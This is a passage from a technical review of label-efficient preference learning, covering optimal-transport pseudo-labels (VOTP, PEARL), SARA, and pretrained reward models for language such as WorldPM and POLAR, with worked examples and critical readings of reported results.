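Park and colleagues chose their queries by ensemble disagreement, which suits this method well because it sends the teacher the pairs on which the networks disagree and leaves the obvious ones to be labelled by the program. With a scripted teacher and a fixed budget of a few hundred labels, SURF reached nearly 100% success on a robot-arm task where PEBBLE reached about 50%. In Metcalf and colleagues' locomotion runs, SURF at 50 labels needed about a third as many labels as PEBBLE with disagreement sampling.

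### Optimal transport between clips

Optimal transport matches two collections in the way that takes the least total work. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with piles of sand. The work of reshaping one pile into another depends on how much sand moves and how far. The transport plan that takes the least work shows which parts of the two piles correspond.

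*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to clips of behaviour. The method, VOTP, turns each clip into a feature vector using S3D, a network pretrained on videos of people's everyday activities. The distance between two clips is the distance between their vectors.

In an invented example, the teacher has compared two clips. In A the robot opens a drawer, in B its hand misses the handle, and the teacher prefers A. Clips C and D have no label. Each clip has a weight of 0.5, so every row and column of the plan must add up to 0.5:

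| Labelled clip | Distance to C | Distance to D | Weight sent to C | Weight sent to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, rejected | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The plan with the lowest transport cost sends all of A to C and all of B to D, at a cost of 1.5. Luu and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which is faster and gives a plan like the one in the table, with some weight on the worse matches.

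The plan $\mu$ then gives a score for the unlabelled pair:

$$S(C,D) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} R_{ij}\,\big(\mu_{iC}\,\mu_{jD} - \mu_{iD}\,\mu_{jC}\big)$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is 1 if the teacher preferred clip $i$ to clip $j$, −1 if the teacher preferred $j$, and 0 if the teacher had no preference. (The paper uses the opposite signs.) For A and B, the bracket is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The sum counts the pair twice, once in each order, which gives 0.30. Dividing by the largest possible score, 0.5, gives 0.6. The score is positive, so the pseudo-label marks C as better than D.

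Now suppose that C and D both show the drawer opening, at distances of 1 and 1.5 from A and 4 each from B. Half of the total weight still has to come from B, so the plan can't match both clips to A alone. With the same amount of softening, the weights become 0.27 and 0.23 and the score falls to 0.09. VOTP discards pairs that score below a threshold, which was between 0.35 and 0.45 on the simulated robot arm, so it would discard this pair. The unsoftened plan would have given the pair the maximum score of 1. Besides saving computing time, softening therefore allows the score to reflect how doubtful a match is.

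### VOTP with ten labels

Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. Each run started with ten labelled pairs and another 10,000 unlabelled pairs for locomotion or 50,000 for the robot arm. A scripted teacher gave the labels, except on the first Hopper dataset, where the researchers used human labels because no method had worked with scripted ones. They then trained the policy offline with IQL.

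The table shows average scores over five runs (success rates for the last four tasks). The zero-reward column is a control in which the policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere. In the true-label column, a scripted teacher labelled the additional pairs too.

| Task | Zero reward | 10 labels only | 10 labels + SURF | 10 labels + VOTP | True labels throughout | VOTP's pseudo-label accuracy |
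|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28 | 37 | 9 | 91 | 91 | not given |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 54 | 89 | 66 | 106 | 102 | 90% |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19 | 32 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 99% |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 101 | 103 | 103 | 108 | 110 | 94% |
| Door Open | 60 | 37 | 74 | 84 | 90 | 93% |
| Drawer Open | 61 | 36 | 58 | 71 | 80 | 97% |
| Plate Slide | 38 | 15 | 23 | 58 | 62 | 95% |
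| Sweep Into | 47 | 36 | 41 | 58 | 59 | 67% |

On locomotion, VOTP's average equals that of training with true labels throughout. On the robot arm it is 68, compared with 73 for true labels. (The paper prints 80 for the latter, which doesn't match its own rows.)

Comparing VOTP with a baseline that uses only the ten labels overstates VOTP's benefit on the robot arm. That baseline averaged 31, well below the 51 of a policy with no reward information. It is better to measure VOTP against the gap between 51 and 71, the average with the true reward. VOTP closes about four fifths of that gap, while SURF, at 49, closes none of it. LiRE, which builds ranked lists of clips, came closest to VOTP with 64.

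Luu and colleagues also varied the number of labels, which allows a rough estimate of how many VOTP saves. Ordinary training needed 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on locomotion and about 1,000 on the robot arm. On Door Open, VOTP exceeded the true reward's 79% with ten labels, about 100 times fewer than ordinary training needed. On the first Hopper dataset, it needed 5 to 10 times fewer. VOTP had no such advantage on the first Walker2d dataset, and ten labels weren't enough to match the true reward on Drawer Open and Sweep Into.

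None of the baselines used disagreement to select pairs. Luu and colleagues say that active query selection could be combined with VOTP, but they didn't try it. Even if disagreement sampling halved the number of labels the baseline needs on Door Open, the baseline would still need about 50 times as many as VOTP, though this comparison covers only one task and one level of performance.

VOTP averaged 75.5 on seven datasets with human labels, compared with 78.6 with scripted labels. Most of the drop came from the second Walker2d dataset, where the score fell from 108 to 91, which is lower than the score with zero reward.

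In tests on a physical Sawyer arm, VOTP used five human labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with the banana and 7 of 10 with the drawer, while training on the labels alone succeeded in 5 of 10 on each task. These differences are small enough to be chance. The learned rewards differed more clearly. The model trained only on the human labels gave high reward to part of a failed attempt to lift the banana, while VOTP's reward separated failure from success.

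### PEARL: matching tasks by their internal distances

VOTP compares clips of the same robot doing the same task. Clips from different tasks may not be comparable at all, for instance because the two states contain different numbers of variables. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, get round this with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which measures distances only within each task. It looks for the matching $T$ under which clips that are close together in the old task correspond to clips that are close together in the new one:

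$$\min_{T}\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

The old task's clips are $x_i$ and the new task's clips are $y_j$. The inferred label for a new pair is the average of the old labels, weighted by how well each old pair matches it:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

A program rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds them to a definite preference.

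Two clips per task are too few to match by distance, because the single distance between them stays the same if they swap places, so both matchings fit equally well. Three can be enough. Suppose the old task has two successful clips at a distance of 1 from each other and a failed clip at a distance of 5 from both. In the new task, P and Q are 1 apart and R is 5 from both. Matching R to the failed clip reproduces every distance, so P and Q are labelled as preferred to R. But if P and Q are two similar failures and R is the only success, the distances are the same and the inferred labels are reversed.

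Liu and colleagues took just four clips from each old task. For the Meta-World tasks, a skilled policy produced two and a random policy the other two. Labelling every pair takes six comparisons. For the new task, the program sorted the recorded clips into two clusters, drew two from each, matched these four to the old four, and repeated this with other clips until it had 100 to 1,000 pseudo-labels. The baseline was the Preference Transformer (PT), trained on the same number of true labels from the new task. The robust version in the last column is a modification of PT that allows for wrong labels. Where there are two numbers, the labels came from Button Press and Faucet Close respectively:

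| New task | True labels for the baseline | Pseudo-label accuracy | Success, true labels | Success, pseudo-labels | Success, pseudo-labels, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Open | 100 | 87%, 87% | 89 | 86, 85 | 88, 89 |
| Door Close | 100 | 78%, 72% | 95 | 60, 73 | 78, 86 |
| Drawer Open | 500 | 77%, 77% | 97 | 81, 79 | 84, 91 |
| Sweep Into | 1,000 | 70%, 68% | 86 | 77, 72 | 80, 75 |
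| Moving a can | 500 | 70% | 36 | 33 | 35 |
| Lifting a cube | 500 | 63% | 69 | 62 | 74 |

(The labels for the last two tasks came from a task in which the arm puts a square nut on a rod.)

Across all ten transfers, the robust version averaged 93% of the baseline's success rate without any labels on the new task. A cruder method that directly compared clips across tasks averaged 38% success on Meta-World, while PEARL averaged 84%.

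However, the recorded behaviour for the Meta-World tasks came from PEBBLE runs with 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels on those same tasks. PEARL used none of these labels, but it used behaviour that they had helped produce. A laboratory with a new task would first have to obtain such data some other way, as with the last two tasks, whose recordings came from human operators. Liu and colleagues also did not report how well a policy does on this data with an uninformative reward. In VOTP's control, a policy trained with a reward of zero reached 60% success on Door Open.

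PEARL's accuracies depend on the new task but hardly on the old one, and using 8 or 16 old clips instead of 4 made almost no difference. PEARL may therefore transfer only the way skilled clips and random clips differ in their spacing, which would be similar for many robot-arm tasks. This would help a robot learn to complete a task, but not to do it gently or from the left. Liu and colleagues also report that performance drops on locomotion, where the gap between tasks is larger.

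Another test mixed true labels with pseudo-labels to a total of 100. With five true labels on Window Open, the robust version did better than PT with 100 true labels. This would be a twentyfold reduction in labels if PT needed all 100, or about ninefold counting the six old comparisons. As with VOTP, the baselines did not include disagreement sampling.

### How wrong pseudo-labels spread

A wrong pseudo-label does the most damage when the model that produced it also learns from it. Suppose a walker's reward model was trained on a few labels that favoured the faster clip, and now wrongly predicts with 99.5% confidence that the teacher would prefer a fast shuffle to a slow upright walk. With a threshold of 0.99, SURF uses this prediction as a label. Training on it and its crops raises the scores of other fast shuffles, so more pairs of this kind pass the threshold. If the other networks learn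 the same preference, disagreement sampling will skip these pairs, and the teacher may never correct the mistake.

This may be what happened on Hopper, where adding SURF's pseudo-labels to ten true ones lowered the score from 37 to 9 on one dataset and from 89 to 66 on the other. Luu and colleagues, who tried both of SURF's thresholds, attribute the drop to inaccurate pseudo-labels that reinforced the model's early errors. The pseudo-labels had less effect, good or bad, when there were more true labels. When Liu and colleagues added them to PT with 100 to 1,000 true labels, the average on Meta-World stayed at 92%.

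Nearly identical clips cause a different problem, which *STRAPPER* (2023) calls the similarity trap. If two strides differ only in one small misstep, cropping can remove the misstep from the worse clip. A method that requires the same preference before and after cropping then trains the model on contradictory targets. *STRAPPER* trains a second model on the first one's pseudo-labels and adds a regularisation term to handle such pairs.

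VOTP avoids the feedback loop because its encoder stays fixed, so a wrong pseudo-label can't produce others. The threshold also removes doubtful pseudo-labels. Raising it generally improved the policy, but on Hopper a very high threshold left too few pairs. Luu and colleagues tuned the threshold for each domain, which would be harder without a true reward to check against.

PEARL has no threshold and keeps every label, though about a quarter are wrong. To handle these errors, its reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each step's reward. Training uses the usual loss on the means, plus the same loss with a smaller weight on rewards sampled from the predicted distributions. A further term penalises variances that are too small, because the model would otherwise shrink them towards zero. Sampling presumably makes it harder to fit a single odd label by slightly adjusting the predicted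 rewards, so the model relies more on patterns that many labels share.

With PEARL's pseudo-labels on Meta-World, this robust version raised PT's average success from 76% to 84%. True labels gave 92%, so the robust version closed about half the gap. Robust training also helped when Liu and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of true labels, especially at the higher rates.

### SARA: similarity as the reward

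Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, use similarity without making any pseudo-labels. Their method, SARA, puts all the preferred clips into one set and all the rejected clips into another, and forgets which clip the teacher compared with which. One transformer encodes each clip, and a second turns a random half of a set into a single vector. A contrastive loss pulls the vectors of the two preferred halves together and pushes them away from those of the rejected halves. After training, the whole preferred set gets one vector $z_p^*$, and the reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between this vector and the encoding of the behaviour so far:

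$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*)$$

Since the halves change in every round of training, a mislabelled clip has little influence on the vector for the set. Rajaram and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the labels in existing datasets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs. These are averages of the scores on six tasks, with eight runs per task:

| Labels flipped | PT | PT without the worst-fitting labels | DPPO | SARA |
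|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

SARA's average didn't change until more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. With the original labels, it scored about the same as PT, so its advantage is in tolerating wrong labels. Rajaram and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 against each baseline, but their test treats the four error rates on each task as independent, which overstates the evidence. They kept the number of labels fixed for each dataset and didn't include disagreement sampling, so these results don't show that SARA needs fewer labels.

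Discarding the pairings also loses information. If the teacher prefers a bad fall to a worse one, the bad fall joins the preferred set. This does little harm if most preferred clips are good, but early in PEBBLE's training most clips are bad. The reward is also highest for behaviour that resembles the typical preferred clip, so a walker that became better than all the preferred clips might get less reward as a result.

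### How much depends on the measure of similarity

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues stress that the choice of distance determines which clips count as a good match. With the same clips and labels, a different distance can give a different plan and therefore different pseudo-labels.

In VOTP, the choice of encoder affected results more than the choice of distance measure. Networks pretrained on video generally led to better policies than networks pretrained on single images, especially on Walker2d and Door Open, where the motion itself may distinguish a good clip. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance changed the average over six tasks only from 71.3 to 70.7. New lighting, textures or moving backgrounds in the unlabelled clips also made little difference, with averages between 74% and 82% on two tasks, compared with 78% without these changes.

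VOTP's lead over SURF isn't due to its encoder alone, though. When Luu and colleagues kept VOTP's features but gave each unlabelled pair the label of the most similar labelled pair, the resulting policies were clearly worse than VOTP's.

On Sweep Into, only 67% to 70% of the pseudo-labels from VOTP and PEARL were correct. PEARL compares positions and VOTP compares video, so the task itself is probably difficult for both. An attempt succeeds when a small puck drops into a hole, but the drop may change either kind of distance very little.

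The rewards in these benchmarks mostly depend on things a camera can see. In the earlier example, a teacher prefers a robot to press a button gently. If a gentle press and a hard press look the same on video, S3D gives both clips the same features. The transport plan therefore treats them identically, the bracket in VOTP's score is zero, and the teacher's answer contributes nothing to any pseudo-label. As with REED, the reward model can learn about force only from true labels, and there are only ten of those, compared with up to 50,000 pseudo-labels that don't reflect force.

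## Pretrained reward models for language

VOTP takes its features from a network pretrained on videos of everyday activities. Reward models for text rely far more on pretraining. They start as language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Designers replace the last layer with a linear layer, called the reward head, that turns the network's final vector into a score. They then train the model on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, usually with the Bradley-Terry loss.

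The baseline for text therefore already has a pretrained representation, and the methods below add to it, for example with votes from public forums or an extra loss on the labelled answers. Most of the reported gains are in accuracy or in the quality of the trained policy at a fixed number of labels, so they can't be converted into label savings.

### Next tokens and next states

In text, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added. REED's next-state prediction would be trivial here because the network would only have to copy its input. A language model instead learns to predict the action, so it models the writer's behaviour rather than the environment's response.

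The analogy works better for what the text describes. To predict how a story continues after someone knocks a glass off a table, a network has to represent that glasses fall and break. It also has to represent opinions, because people write about what annoys them and which answers are wrong. An encoder trained on a robot arm's motion can leave out the laptop under the coffee mug, whereas text includes accounts of people spilling coffee on laptops. Features learned from text are therefore more likely to include what a teacher cares about. But training on text doesn't favour true claims, since a popular falsehood can be as easy to predict as its correction.

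A robot's reward model adds up a score for every step, whereas a text reward model usually computes one score from the vector at the last token. The argument from linear features would apply if designers trained only the reward head, which has perhaps a few thousand weights. But they usually train the whole network on the comparisons, and it has billions of weights.

### Forum votes before human labels

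In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pre-training between next-token training and fine-tuning on human labels. In this stage, the network learns from comparisons taken from public websites such as StackExchange, where users vote on answers to each other's questions. They then fine-tuned on sets as small as 500 and 5,000 comparisons, and found that the network learned more from the same labels if it had been through the extra stage. They tested on comparisons from the same datasets, so the results don't show whether the benefit carries over to other kinds of prompt.

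*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with 15 million comparisons and models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each forum post, a program samples two replies and treats the one with more net votes as preferred. Nobody was asked to compare the replies for this purpose, so it's fair not to count these votes as labels.

The choice of forum matters a lot. With 800,000 comparisons from each site, a model trained on StackExchange scored 84% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. Surprisingly, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83%. It also predicted which answers chatbot users prefer as well as the model trained on the whole site, although probably few of those users were asking about mathematics.

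Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the largest model on three sets of preference labels, with and without the forum stage. Each cell gives the accuracy without it, then with it, after correcting for the length and formatting of the answers:

| The model has to pick | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer a chatbot user chose | 64.8, 66.7 | 65.1, 66.9 | 68.1, 68.9 |
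| The correct maths solution | 69.9, 77.2 | 72.8, 78.2 | 79.4, 83.0 |
| The working program | 60.8, 69.3 | 67.3, 70.2 | 72.2, 73.5 |
| The sound answer over a polished but flawed one | 83.1, 89.8 | 87.3, 88.1 | 87.9, 87.5 |
| The less harmful answer | 69.4, 70.3 | 69.6, 68.4 | 60.5, 60.0 |
| Average gain over all 18 tests | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The average gain shrinks from 3.3 points to almost nothing as the number of labels grows. REED's savings shrank similarly on two of its three locomotion tasks, perhaps for the same reason.

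This table cannot show how many labels the forum stage saves, because the three label sets come from different sources, with different prompts and annotators. On the maths test, the model with the forum stage scored higher with 7,000 labels than the model without it did with 100,000, but this apparent saving of more than fourteenfold may partly reflect those differences. On the harmlessness test, the model without the forum stage scored nine points lower with 800,000 labels than with 7,000, so the sets differ in more than size. Measuring the saving would require fine-tuning on subsets of a single dataset.

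The gains are also largest on maths and coding tasks, where human labels are least necessary because a program can check the solution or run the code. Wang and colleagues note that such checks now supply much of the reward on these tasks, but they consider reward models indispensable for subjective judgements, where no rule is available. On such judgements, the forum stage improved the prediction of chatbot users' choices by only one to two points, and lengthening it did not improve the model's subjective judgements before fine-tuning.

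One reason may be style. Early in the forum stage, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the better reply was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. Favouring the longer reply was easy and usually correct. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter reply was better rose slowly over millions of comparisons, as the model relied less on length. A reward model trained on 500 labels without the forum stage could easily learn little more than to favour longer replies. However, some of the people and AI systems that judge chatbot answers prefer long ones, so a model that has stopped rewarding length can lose accuracy on their judgements.

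### Where an answer is heading

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, get their extra training signal from the labelled answers themselves. They train the reward model so that its vector at each token reflects how the answer will turn out. For each labelled pair, a program picks an earlier and a later token from the preferred answer, and the loss pulls their vectors together. The program also picks one token from the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer, and the loss pushes those two vectors apart. If $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the cosine similarities of these two pairs, the loss is

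$$L_C = -\log \sigma(f^+) - \log\big(1-\sigma(f^-)\big), \qquad L = L_R + \lambda L_C$$

where $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, $L_R$ is the usual preference loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. (The paper prints $L_C$ without the minus signs, which would reverse its effect.)

If $f^+$ is 0.8 and $f^-$ is 0.3, the loss is 0.37 + 0.85, or 1.23 after rounding. An encoder that gave every token the same vector would make both cosines 1 and raise the loss to 0.31 + 1.31, or 1.63 after rounding. The contrastive loss therefore discourages representation collapse, as REED's does.

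The later token can be any distance ahead, so the method is more like the successor measure in FB-PbRL than REED's one-step prediction. But it needs preference labels to determine which answer to treat as the goal. Its advantage is that it gets more training signal from each label. One comparison whose preferred answer has 100 tokens provides 4,950 pairs of an earlier and a later token. SURF's cropping similarly creates multiple training examples from one label.

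The loss can also penalise correct steps. If a rejected maths solution is correct until a slip in the last line, most of its tokens belong to correct steps, but the loss still pushes their vectors away from those of the preferred solution. If the data include many solutions to the same problem, the correct steps should also appear in preferred solutions, which would partly cancel the error.

Nath and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes code to solve maths problems. Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution, so the labels came from checking answers, not from human preferences. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. The method raised AUROC over that of the same model trained on the preference loss alone, by about 0.05 and 0.09 on two benchmarks whose training problems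 the model had seen, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, it raised accuracy by 2.3%.

The vectors can also help judge a half-finished solution, by measuring how close it comes to the average vector of the preferred answers. Nath and colleagues used this measure to abandon unpromising solutions, and discarded up to 55% of the generated tokens without losing accuracy. This reduces computation but not the number of labels needed. The gain in AUROC on the maths tests doesn't reflect a reduction in labels either, because both models trained on the same comparisons.

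### Keeping the ability to write

Training on comparisons can damage the representation that made the language model useful. The reward head starts with random weights, and its first gradients update all the layers below. If only a few thousand comparisons constrain those layers, the network can lose features that aren't needed to fit those comparisons. Askell and colleagues had already found that their forum stage needed a next-token loss alongside the comparison loss.

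*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduces GRM, a method that keeps the language model's original token-prediction layer and adds a reward head to the same network. The reward head trains on the preference loss while the token layer trains on a text-generation loss, so the shared layers must support both tasks.

One version of the text-generation loss is DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model to favour preferred answers without a separate reward model:

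$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current network writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{ref}$ is the same probability under the original language model. The preferred answer is $y_c$, the rejected one is $y_r$, and $\beta$ is a constant. A simpler version saves memory by dropping $\pi_{ref}$ and directly comparing the current network's probabilities for the two answers.

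The loss can treat the same pair differently with and without the reference model. Suppose the preferred answer is longer and has a log-probability of −80 under both the trained network and the reference model, while the rejected answer has −40 under both. With the reference model, each answer's log-probability differs from its reference value by zero, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Without it, the gap between the answers is −40, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss is 4.0. The gradient is nearly twice as large for the same network. The simpler version therefore puts more weight on pairs in which the preferred answer is longer, because longer texts have lower total probabilities.

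Unlike REED's next-state prediction, the DPO term uses no unlabelled data. It trains on the same preference pairs as the reward head, so it can protect existing features but can't add knowledge from other data. The title names better generalisation as the benefit, meaning accuracy on prompts unlike those in the training set. That could reduce the number of labels needed for a new domain, but measuring the reduction would require testing with several different numbers of labels.

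### POLAR: telling policies apart

Many different language models can answer the same prompt, and each has its own habits. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use this as a pre-training task called POLAR. A program takes the opening of a text, has one language model continue it twice and has another continue it once. The reward model must give a higher score to the two continuations by the same model, $A_1$ and $A_2$, than to a mixed pair:

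$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big)$$

The loss is again Bradley-Terry, but the program records which model wrote each text, so it can produce any number of comparisons without asking a person. Dou and colleagues used 3.6 trillion tokens of such text from 184 language models and training checkpoints for their larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model.

Recognising an author may seem far removed from judging quality. Dou and colleagues justify it with a standard result. When reinforcement learning also penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

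$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{init}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

If the best policy is four times as likely as the initial one to write some answer, that answer's reward is 1.39$\beta$ higher than the reward of an answer equally likely under both. In this sense, a reward function measures how strongly an answer suggests that the desired policy wrote it rather than the initial one. But neither the formula nor the pre-training task specifies which policy is desirable.

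POLAR learns human preferences from 150,000 examples in which people ranked three answers. The best answer serves as a reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst when comparing each with that reference. When POLAR later supplies the reward for training another language model, every prompt also comes with a reference answer. In the POLAR experiments, stronger language models wrote 1.25 million of these reference answers.

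One of Dou and colleagues' examples shows how much the reward depends on the reference. The prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answers "three" in one plain sentence. A correct answer in slightly different words scored −1.3, one that counted the letters before giving the correct total scored −6.5, and a plain wrong answer scored −9.5. The correct answer that showed its working was therefore 5.2 points below the other correct answer but only 3.0 above the wrong one. As with SARA, the reward partly measures similarity to an approved example, which will be a handicap if the teacher would have been happy with a different style.

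### Did POLAR need fewer labels?

Dou and colleagues' comparisons don't support their claim that POLAR needs far fewer labels than its competitors. They list 150,000 labels for POLAR, 15.1 million for WorldPM and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, another reward model. WorldPM was first trained on the 15.1 million, nearly all of which are forum votes, and the version they tested then used only 100,000 more labels. Skywork was trained on 80,000 preference pairs, according to the paper's own appendix, so POLAR used almost twice as many labels.

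The abstract highlights accuracy on science and technology questions, where the larger POLAR model scored 81.0% and the best baseline 54.8%. Over all categories, the smaller POLAR model had only a modest lead over the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaging 74.0% against 72.4%, though it is impressive that it did this with a fifteenth of the parameters. Before it had any human rankings, it averaged 66.3%, about the same as using a general-purpose text encoder to measure how similar each answer was to the reference (65.5%).

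A better test of the pre-training is an ablation in which every reward model had the same 150,000 ranked examples. Dou and colleagues used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks. The language model scored 56.5 before this training:

| Reward model used for training | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
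| With reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training accounts for about two thirds of POLAR's advantage over an ordinary reward model, and the use of reference answers accounts for the rest. The language model scored only 56.4 when trained to imitate the reference answers directly, so its gains with POLAR came from the reward model and not just from access to good answers.

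These results are evidence that pre-training produces better policies from the same labels. Measuring how many labels it replaces would require a second ablation, with the ordinary model trained on 300,000 or a million rankings. Pre-training the larger model took 912 GPUs running for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, which makes sense only if many later projects reuse the model.

As on the merging-traffic task, accuracy on held-out preferences poorly predicted policy quality. Reward models without POLAR pre-training had competitive accuracy but produced clearly worse policies. The two sizes of POLAR predicted preferences about equally well, but one language model averaged 56.3 when trained with the larger one and 52.7 with the smaller one.

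### Choosing comparisons on top of pretrained features

Wang, Nath, Dou and their colleagues all trained on fixed sets of comparisons, so their gains come from the representation or the loss. Their results don't show whether choosing the comparisons well would have reduced the number of labels needed even further.

Reward models that start from the same language model may make many of the same mistakes. When Askell and colleagues combined several preference models into an ensemble, accuracy improved by only about 0.5%. This suggests that there may be little disagreement between models to use for selecting questions, but the evidence is weak because averaging models differs from using their disagreements to select questions.

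If the features stay frozen and only a linear reward head learns, a program can instead look for poorly covered feature differences, as it could with Bayesian REX. For a comparison whose two answers differ by the feature vector $x$, a simple measure of uncertainty is

$$u(x) = x^\top A^{-1} x, \qquad A = I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the comparisons already labelled. In an invented example with two features, politeness and accuracy, nine labelled pairs each differ by one unit of politeness and not at all in accuracy. $A$ then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair that differs only in politeness has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a pair that differs only in accuracy has an uncertainty of 1. The program therefore asks about accuracy next.

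The rule is harder to apply well to real features. A language model's vector may hold thousands of numbers, so 500 labels leave most directions uncovered. Many of those directions concern features the teacher may not care about, such as spelling conventions or the language of the answer, and a program that tries to cover them all will waste questions. Forum votes could help by showing which differences between answers people tend to respond to, before anyone pays for a label.
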